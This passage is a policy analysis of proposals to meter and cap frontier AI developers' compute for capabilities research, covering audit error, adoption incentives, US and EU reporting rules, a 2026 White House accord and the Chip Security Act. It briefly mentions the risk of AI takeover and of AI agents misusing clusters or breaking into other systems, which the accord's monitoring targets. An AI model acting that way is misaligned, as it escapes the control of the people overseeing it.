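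The third task is classification. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and the developer estimates how much compute was idle because of breakdowns, spare machines or racks not yet in service. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research, 4 percent to other research, 19 percent to serving customers and 4 percent to classifiers that watch for misuse, while 7 percent is idle. The remaining 2 percent serves customers but also produces training material, so Dean and Larsen count it towards capabilities, for a total of 66 percent.

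The developer then publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also publishes short descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from the research it classified as unrelated to capabilities. Competitors would learn less from this than its frequency suggests, because pre-training, reinforcement learning and experiments all fall under one heading, so a shift of chips from one to another would not show. The start of a large run might not show either, if the same chips had been running experiments the week before.

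Finally, an outside auditor checks the report against the logs and the chips. Dean and Larsen do not think a basic audit could verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies a strong motive to get around it. Compute could be missing from the records, people could describe work misleadingly, and executives could lie or not know what their staff were doing. Dean and Larsen claim that with further safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to mislead them.

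How good that is depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the 6 percent is a share of all compute, it is larger than the 4 percent for other research in the example, so an audit could reveal little about whether a company had raised its safety work from 4 percent to 6 percent. An audit could easily detect a large shift away from capabilities research, which is the change that matters for a slowdown.

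Dean and Larsen propose to slow AI progress by capping each developer's capabilities research at 15 percent of its compute, starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, meaning the burst of very fast progress they expect once AI can do AI research. They expect a year to be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more lasting. They published quickly and have little confidence in any particular detail.

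The formula Tadepalli used to explain Anthropic's acceleration gives a rough estimate of the cap's effect. If software progress grows with research compute to the power 0.45, and research labour stays the same, a drop from 66 to 15 percent would slow progress to (15/66)^0.45, or about 0.51, of its previous pace. In practice the cap should slow it further, because AI agents working on capabilities also run on chips that count towards the 15 percent, so some research labour would be lost too. By the same formula, a developer that reported 15 percent but used 21 would progress about 16 percent faster than an honest one, which would weaken the cap but not ruin it.

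A capped developer could still use its chips for other work. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a slowdown, capabilities research falls to about 20 percent of computing, while serving customers rises from 19 percent to 51 percent and safety-related uses also grow. The company would sell more of its computing, provided it could find the customers. That makes a cap easier to accept than an outright pause, although the company would still fall behind any rival that ignored the cap.

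### What counts as capabilities research

The method depends on separating capabilities research from other work, and Dean and Larsen classify each job by its effects, not its purpose. Experiments on algorithms, the production and filtering of training data, and the training of more capable models clearly count as capabilities research. A lot of other work is harder to classify. For example, researchers can also learn which training methods worked from tests for dangerous skills, and a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful.

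Anthropic used a different criterion for the 14-day wait. As Parekh describes it, the company won't use a new model for research *aimed* at making future models more capable, but safety and security work can continue. A rule based on aims is easier for honest researchers to follow because they know what they are trying to do, but harder for an auditor to enforce because a developer whose project has two benefits can cite only the one the rule allows.

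Judging by effects avoids that problem but could discourage safety research. Under a 15 percent cap, a safety experiment that happened to improve the model would leave less room for the developer's most promising capabilities work. A manager would then have a reason to cancel it or to choose a safety project with fewer practical uses. If the cap is meant to give safety research time to catch up, this would work against its purpose.

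Dean and Larsen reply that the exact definition matters little, provided a company cannot make large capability gains from work that falls outside it. That goal is sensible, but an auditor who has to sign off a report every two weeks will often not yet know what a research project will lead to.

The published project descriptions would give outsiders some protection. If the developer draws 30 projects at random, in proportion to the compute they used, the chance that at least one mislabelled project appears is

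1 − (1 − f)^30

where f is the mislabelled share of the compute in that category. When f is 10 percent, the chance is about 96 percent. When f is 2 percent, it is about 45 percent, but repeated reports would soon raise it. The difficulty comes afterwards, since a reader has to recognise the project as capabilities research from a short description that the company wrote. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a project that plainly belongs under the other heading than at settling the hard cases.

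### When acceptance would pay

Dean and Larsen argue that audited disclosures would let competitors and the public trust a company that says it is slowing down. Whether the company itself gains from this depends on how many of its rivals are under the same meter. An inequality puts the trade-off in a simple form. A developer accepts metering if

q × A + S ≥ L + C + O

where q is the share of its rivals' computing under the same meter, from 0 to 1. A is the value of full assurance about those rivals. S stands for the benefits that arrive regardless of what rivals do, such as public trust or better security. On the cost side, L is leakage of secrets, C is the loss of control over the company's own decisions, and O is overhead. Rearranging gives the point at which refusal turns to acceptance:

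q* = (L + C + O − S) / A

The following numbers are purely illustrative, in millions of dollars a year. Let overhead be 400, which is about 1 percent of compute spending at Anthropic's recent rate. Let leakage cost 500, loss of control 300, and let the other benefits be worth 300. If full assurance is worth 1,500, then

q* = (500 + 300 + 400 − 300) / 1,500 = 0.6

The developer accepts once the meter covers 60 percent of its rivals' computing. Suppose it has four rivals of equal size:

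| Rivals already metered | q | Benefits (q × A + S) | Costs (L + C + O) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 1,200 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0.25 | 675 | 1,200 | Refuse |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1,050 | 1,200 | Refuse |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1,425 | 1,200 | Accept |
| 4 | 1 | 1,800 | 1,200 | Accept |

If all five companies face the same numbers, there are two stable outcomes. In the first, nobody is metered, and no company wants to go first because it would lose 900. In the second, everybody is metered, each company is 600 better off than if none were, and none wants to leave. To move from the first to the second, three companies would have to accept metering at a loss before a fourth found it worthwhile. Each company could therefore refuse metering even if all five would prefer a metered industry.

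Developers would accept metering more readily if leakage cost them less. Lifland thinks public disclosure is desirable but less essential than verification, so a developer could show the results only to an auditor and a regulator. If that cut the cost of leakage, L, from 500 to 200, the threshold would fall to 0.4, and two metered rivals would be enough to persuade the next company.

A developer will go first if S alone covers the costs. Something like this may explain why Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators on its own. It limited leakage by keeping the right to redact METR's report, and it expected to benefit in other ways. Amodei describes one benefit in his second essay, where he says many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice once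 a few recruits have done so. If the same happened with audits, going first would raise S for Anthropic and eventually q as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think will get them hired, leading other companies to overestimate how much it matters.

The inequality probably makes acceptance look too easy in one respect. It assumes that assurance grows in proportion to q, so metering half the rivals provides half the value. But one unmetered competitor can spoil a slowdown for everyone. If assurance were worth q² × A, the threshold would rise from 0.6 to about 0.77, and three out of four rivals would no longer be enough.

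A also varies between companies. It is high for a developer that would like to slow down and doesn't only because of its rivals. A developer that intends to race whatever the others do gains much less, and might prefer that nobody can see how fast anyone is going. In the example, if A is below 900, the threshold is above 1, and the developer refuses even when all of its rivals have accepted. The public statements of Altman, Hassabis and Musk imply that A is high for their companies, but they are weak evidence because making them required no sacrifice.

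### Antitrust, China and free endorsements

The obvious solution in the example is for each company to promise the others that it will accept if they all do, but that may be illegal. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Antitrust law is the most likely obstacle because it restricts agreements among competitors to compete less, and a joint cap on research could look like such an agreement.

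A company that publishes audited figures on its own initiative should face much less legal risk. Frequent exchanges of detailed commercial data can still help competitors collude, which is another reason to give the details to an auditor and publish only broad totals. The legal risk therefore comes mainly from the cap and only slightly from the meter. A law requiring disclosure from every frontier developer would remove the need for any agreement and bring q close to 1 among the companies it covered. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that developers must already publish under California's SB 53, then moving the figures to financial filings or to a regulation with serious penalties. They expect legal liability to make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully themselves.

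No American law would cover Chinese developers. In the worked example, if companies that refused metering held more than 40 percent of the computing owned by a developer's rivals, q could never reach 0.6. Even a smaller Chinese share could be decisive if the developer feared losing to China more than to a domestic competitor.

Parekh reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A cap that delayed progress by a year could erase that lead if Chinese companies kept to their present course, while the 60 to 90 day wait would leave some of it. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers the objection by saying that the US has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

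Lifland thinks the lead is much too short either way. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so the US probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the US was serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing. He also thinks capping research exposes less to theft than delaying training, because a company that runs fewer experiments has fewer unused discoveries for China to steal.

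Much of this disagreement is about slowing down rather than measurement. A developer could publish audited reports while working at full speed. It would lose ground to Chinese competitors only through the overhead of reporting and any information the reports revealed. An American company that rejects the cap because of Chinese competition therefore still has reason to consider the audit.

The endorsements also may not mean much. O'Callahan, who signed the employees' letter, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He thinks some critics look for hidden motives, such as hype or a wish to control regulation, partly because it would be disturbing to believe the signatories meant it. Karpf is willing to treat Amodei's concern as genuine but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf also points out that the company asking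 for a slowdown was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to preserve its lead.

A company gives up little by making a statement, sincere or not, so sincerity alone does not show what it would accept. Some of what followed required greater sacrifice. Amodei notes, according to Parekh, that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and began moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security. OpenAI gave competitors figures it would normally have kept to itself. These choices are better evidence of what the two companies would accept than any reply to an essay. But each company decided for itself what to give up, and could reverse the decision.

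Audited disclosure would take away part of that choice. Anthropic's record here is less encouraging, because the compute check it dropped during METR's assessment was a small version of what Dean and Larsen propose.

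## Reporting to governments: the US order, the EU rules and the White House accord

Dean and Larsen hope that the law will eventually compel developers to publish audited figures on their computing. Governments have already taken steps toward this. From late 2023, the United States required companies to report their largest training runs, but it dropped the requirement after less than fifteen months. The European Union has a similar requirement, which is still in force. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for outside auditors but apparently not for measuring computing.

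### The American reporting duty

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information "on an ongoing basis" from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health. Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from attack, and who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

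Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster whose theoretical peak reached 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. Running at 30 percent of its peak, such a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in about 39 days.

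The government would therefore have known where the largest clusters were and when one was used for a very large run, but not what they were used for the rest of the time. Most of the experiments that take up the bulk of research compute were presumably too small to report.

The order also directed the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model on their machines. It included no equivalent for American customers, who would report on themselves.

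The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), the answers were meant to show the government some of AI companies' most sensitive projects. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) noted that the public has learned very little about how these exchanges went.

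On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed turning the survey into quarterly reports. Under the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email BIS about any run above 10^26 operations or any new large cluster, including those it planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that later had nothing to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

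The BIS draft also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third, a chip's basic step in AI work, counted as two operations. Without such a convention, two companies' reported figures for the same run could differ by a factor of two.

The draft was more intrusive than a meter in one respect, because BIS would have learned about most large runs before they started, while a meter can only show what a cluster is doing or has already done. However, BIS would have had to rely on the company's own account of those runs. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect records and premises and to take sworn testimony, but BIS's proposed procedure consisted only of emails, questions and corrections.

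### What the industry objected to

Three trade associations filed comments on 11 October 2024, and none of them asked BIS to abandon reporting. They mainly complained that four reports a year were too many. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) proposed one or two a year, with 60 days to answer questions. The Software & Information Industry Association's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) also proposed one or two. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed only one.

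This change would have affected whether the government heard about training runs in advance. With one report a year covering plans for the next six months, a developer could decide on a run soon after reporting, start it seven months later and finish it before the next report was due, so the government would hear about it only afterwards. Quarterly reports would leave a much smaller gap, although a developer could still plan and complete a 39-day run between two reports.

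BIS had estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. All three associations thought this was much too low. The Chamber said a report would need input from the teams that run the computing infrastructure, build the models and test them, and from lawyers and the staff who forecast customers' demand for compute.

Confidentiality was the other main concern. BIS had promised to keep the reports confidential, and the Defense Production Act forbids publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. CCIA and the Chamber still wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records. SIIA objected to sending the reports by email, citing recent breaches of government systems. The objection was reasonable, since an inbox containing every American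 frontier developer's plans for the next six months would be an obvious target for spies.

The associations accepted compute measurement fairly easily. CCIA and SIIA wanted BIS to adopt the Frontier Model Forum's principles for counting compute so that figures would be comparable. SIIA was warier of safety judgements, writing that outside evaluators provide valuable information but are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is suitable for release.

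These comments are only indirect evidence about any particular developer, because each association speaks for many companies. Other groups wanted BIS to go further. *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, recommended fuller quarterly reports and a registry of chips to track large clusters.

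The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly. A president can revoke a reporting duty that rests on an executive order. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the duty ended immediately, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The BIS rule was still a draft. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Meta board member, had criticised the order, arguing that onerous regulation would hold America back while China moved ahead.

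The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 did not restore the reporting duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that companies may volunteer new models for government examination up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. A classified test of a model's hacking ability now determines which models qualify, rather than the amount of computing used to train them. The Congressional Research Service also repeats a concern from 2024 that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

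### The European duty

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The 100,000-chip cluster described above would reach that amount in under four days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025.

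Developers must also keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. It includes the computing used in training, how long training took, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Together these figures can reveal more than each does alone. Suppose a developer reports 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 90 days and 300 gigawatt-hours:

average power = 300 GWh / 2,160 hours ≈ 139 megawatts

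A reader who knows that the developer used H100s, and that each draws about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment, can calculate that the cluster had about 99,000 chips. The total FLOP then implies an efficiency of about 30 percent, a figure developers would rather keep secret. The calculation works only if the developer measured its energy use. The Act lets a developer that does not know its energy use estimate it from the computing resources, and the reader's result would then mostly reflect the developer's own assumptions.

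The Act's confidentiality clause therefore matters to developers. It requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need, and secure what they collect. American trade associations had wanted similar protections from BIS.

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to help. None of these powers puts a meter on a cluster, and the compute figure still comes from the developer, as Ansari found. The EU adds a penalty for getting that figure wrong. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

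That power began only on 2 August 2026, under the Act's timetable. By December the Commission had held it for four months, probably too short to take a disputed case from a document request to a fine. Models on the market before August 2025, including Meta's Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. *Meta Refuses to Sign EU's Voluntary AI Safety Guidelines* gives Llama 4 as an example of a model above the threshold.

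### Who signed the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted a voluntary code to help developers comply. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months late according to *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025). The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

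The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and France's Mistral AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not among them. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. In a statement at the time, xAI supported the safety provisions but called the copyright rules an overreach and said other parts would harm innovation.

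Meta refused to sign the code at all. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). He did not single out the reporting of compute. Refusing to sign did not exempt Meta from that reporting, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that companies outside the code must prove compliance in some other way.

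A company's signature on the EU code of practice is weak evidence that it welcomes reporting, because the law already required the figures. Signing also had benefits. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The signatures do suggest that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google found the code's version of the duties tolerable, given that they had to report anyway.

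### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Later accounts list Musk's company as SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which own much of the hardware developers rent, are not among the listed signatories.

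The two-page accord sets out four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including any danger that they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. It also makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
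- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees repairs.

None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, involves measuring compute, so a company could satisfy them all without counting chip-hours for an outsider. A company might still create some of the records needed for metering, because it needs to know which jobs its AI agents start if it wants to stop them from misusing its clusters. Dean and Larsen would require the same information in their logs. But the accord does not require a company to add up this information by category or show it to anyone, except perhaps its own auditor.

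The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Either the meetings or legislation could lead to a standard for measuring compute. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

For now, the White House accord has no penalties. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Duball also reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but he named no members.

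The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names the same six companies.

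The auditor's appointment is therefore due a month before the standards. Each company will choose its own auditor and write the minimum standards for its own controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no audit result a year later.

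The auditor's role is close to what SIIA had in mind in 2024. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work but has no say in whether the company can release a model.

### Do large companies gain from burdening small ones?

Critics of AI regulation often suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them for their own benefit. In the simplest version, large companies welcome reporting because its cost is roughly fixed, so they can easily afford it while a start-up may struggle to. SIIA warned that quarterly reports could particularly burden emerging companies. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, argued that the draft could disadvantage open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for anyone to use and adapt.

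BIS replied that it expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced, because passing the thresholds requires enormous computing power.

A rough calculation supports BIS. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 93 million H100-hours at 30 percent efficiency, which costs about $185 million at $2 an hour. If the trade associations were right about the burden, and each company needed ten times as many hours as BIS estimated, 3,330 hours of staff time at $300 an hour would cost about $1 million a year. That is about half a percent of the cost of one qualifying run, and 0.0025 percent of the roughly $40 billion a year that Anthropic now spends on compute. The burden is unequal, but only large companies have to bear it.

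The reply is weaker at the European threshold, because a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $18.5 million on the same assumptions, and $1 million of paperwork would add more than 5 percent. As chips become cheaper, companies with smaller budgets will cross either threshold unless regulators raise it. BIS planned to update its criteria for this reason.

The companies' behaviour does not fit very well with the simple argument that large developers wanted reporting rules to hurt their rivals. Their trade associations were unhappy with having to report four times a year. Meta, one of the largest companies affected, refused to sign the European code, while small firms such as Pleias and Black Forest Labs signed it. These small firms are imperfect counterexamples, though, because the demanding safety duties don't apply to firms without the most advanced models.

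Companies can also capture regulation by influencing what the rules contain. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes one element as "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. A company that proposes rules can favour the ones it already follows, but it may equally want a single national standard, which would also help smaller companies that operate in several states.

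Two months later, smaller AI companies complained that Washington was keeping its framework for frontier models private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). That week, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia had attended a White House meeting about the rules. A high threshold does not resolve this complaint, because a growing company that expects to cross it needs to know what will happen when it does, and its largest competitors may already know.

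Metering could be fairer to small companies than paperwork, since much of its cost would rise with the number of chips. If a meter cost 1 percent of the hardware it monitored, as Cankaya hopes, small and large companies would pay in proportion to their clusters. The fixed costs, such as security reviews and negotiations with an auditor, would still favour large companies, as would a technical standard that the accord's six signatories worked out among themselves.

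### Confidential figures, chosen auditors and continuous readings

These arrangements suggest that developers accept occasional confidential figures, or an auditor they have chosen, more readily than they would accept continuous readings by someone else.

| | US order and draft rule | EU AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on computing | Runs above 10^26 operations; location and capacity of large clusters | Notice above 10^25 FLOP; training compute, time and energy | None in the four commitments |
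| Who receives reports | Commerce Department | European Commission | Board committee |
| How someone checks them | Follow-up questions | Document requests and evaluations, with fines | Auditor hired by the company |
| Timing | One survey; quarterly reports proposed | Notice for each model; documents on request | No date for finishing audits |
| Response | Trade associations wanted fewer reports and more secrecy | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code; xAI signed one chapter; Meta refused | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed |
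| Position in December 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Voluntary |

The evidence for the pattern is uneven. Companies had to answer the American survey, so their answers don't show that they accepted it willingly. The comments on the draft rule are more useful because BIS proposed a particular frequency and the associations asked for a lower one. But a quarterly email is very different from a continuous meter reading. None of these arrangements offered developers continuous metering, so it is still a guess that they would refuse it.

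Meta offers the most direct comparison on the choice of auditor. In 2025 it rejected a code that the Commission would use to judge its compliance with a law, but in 2026 it signed an accord under which it hires the auditor and faces no fine. This fits the pattern, but much else had changed. By then Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own, and the president wanted Meta to sign. The accord was also much shorter and vaguer than the code, so Meta had less to object to.

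Anthropic is a partial exception. It signed both documents, but it had separately promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would have much more regular access than either document requires. It too kept some control, by choosing METR as the evaluator and retaining the right to redact METR's report.

The industry's comments also leave the reason for the pattern unclear. Companies may dislike frequent reporting because it takes up their engineers' time or because it exposes their plans. With paper forms, each extra report both takes more staff time and reveals more. A meter, once installed, could report a compute total every minute with hardly any staff time, though most of the hours the Chamber described would go into explaining safety tests, infrastructure and forecasts anyway. A company worried mainly about paperwork should therefore prefer an automatic total to a quarterly questionnaire,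 while one worried about exposure should prefer the questionnaire because it can decide how to word the answers.

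## The Chip Security Act: support for checks on other buyers' chips

Unlike the reporting rules and the accord, which apply to frontier developers, the Chip Security Act would mostly apply to other buyers. The act, which Congress may pass before the end of 2026, is meant to stop smugglers from getting advanced American AI chips into China. It would make exporters prove that their chips had not been diverted.

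*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article by the news site Transformer, cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China in three months of 2025. Typically, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The US Commerce Department has too few staff to investigate many of these cases.

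### Which chips the bill covers

The most detailed recent version is an amendment to the House defence bill from June 2026, which the bill's lead sponsor set out as Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Within a year of the law's enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. Any of these could qualify:

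- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that none of its chips are missing
- location verification by timed signals
- another method that the Secretary finds convincing

The bill's second option, "attestation", is a statement by a company, backed by proof that the company controls the chips, not a cryptographic statement from the chip itself. The Secretary could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies.

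None of the listed mechanisms would measure a chip's computing or show who was using it. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes Chinese AI companies trying to rent Nvidia-powered capacity outside China. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company used over the internet would pass every location check, so Congress is considering separate restrictions on remote access.

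The bill does not cover chips in American data centres. Its requirements begin when a chip goes to a foreign country or is transferred within one, and under a separate clause, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to apply them to chips in the United States. That clause would not stop the government from using another law to inspect a domestic cluster, but the bill provides no new power to do so.

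The bill would cover an American developer's chips in Europe or the Gulf, but the developer or its cloud provider could probably satisfy the Secretary with periodic statements, because that option is meant for American companies that keep continuous control of their hardware. A foreign buyer would be more likely to face inspections or location checks.

Two other provisions come closer to metering. One would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this record should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. Compute accounting would need such a record, but this one would omit every cluster in the United States. The other provision would require the Secretary of Commerce to study stronger mechanisms two years after enactment, including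 ways to prevent a chip's diversion or "unauthorized use". That study might eventually lead to checks on how exported chips are used.

### From a unanimous committee to the defence bill

Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us.

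The committee's rewrite pushed back the bill's deadlines. Rehman points out that the 2025 version allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms, and the committee's version allowed a year. The deadline for studying stronger mechanisms moved from one year to two. After that, the Secretary "may" require them within another two years, whereas the earlier version used "shall". If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due in December 2027, and any stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry explains the delays. She also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler with enough warning could put the right number of chips back before an inspection.

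The June amendment loosened the requirements again. The committee had wanted mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", but Huizenga's amendment ties them to what the Commerce Department recommends after consulting industry. It also allows the final rule to make companies report chips that fail a check, which the committee's version had required. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions held, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

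Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to put the bill and two other export-control measures into the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Nvidia and its rival AMD then lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

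A scandal in November helped the bill's supporters. Reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. Huang stepped down but was back in charge by the end of the month. On 12 November the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, described a "developing consensus" in Congress on limiting chip exports to China.

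Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the measures on 3 December. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. By 4 December they had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. The wording may therefore differ from the June amendment, but Faisal describes the agreed measure as still limited to chips shipped abroad.

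### What Nvidia would bear

Most of the duties would fall on companies that design and export chips, and on their foreign customers. The direct costs look small. Transformer reports estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the software update for location checks might cost less than $1 million, and that the checks would need 100 to 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. By comparison, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in its latest quarter.

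Nvidia has more reason to worry about losing customers. A foreign government might distrust a chip that reports its location to American servers and buy from Huawei instead. Huawei's chips are worse and scarcer, so few buyers could switch quickly, but a chipmaker that plans years ahead would still worry about losing them later.

The industry has mostly argued that the checks might not work. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, which represents a wider range of technology companies, complained to the House committee about "burdensome" tracking and asked for a study of technical feasibility first. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says its representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately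 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) says he recalls them responding, "yeah, of course we can do this." His memory is the only evidence, since Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm the story.

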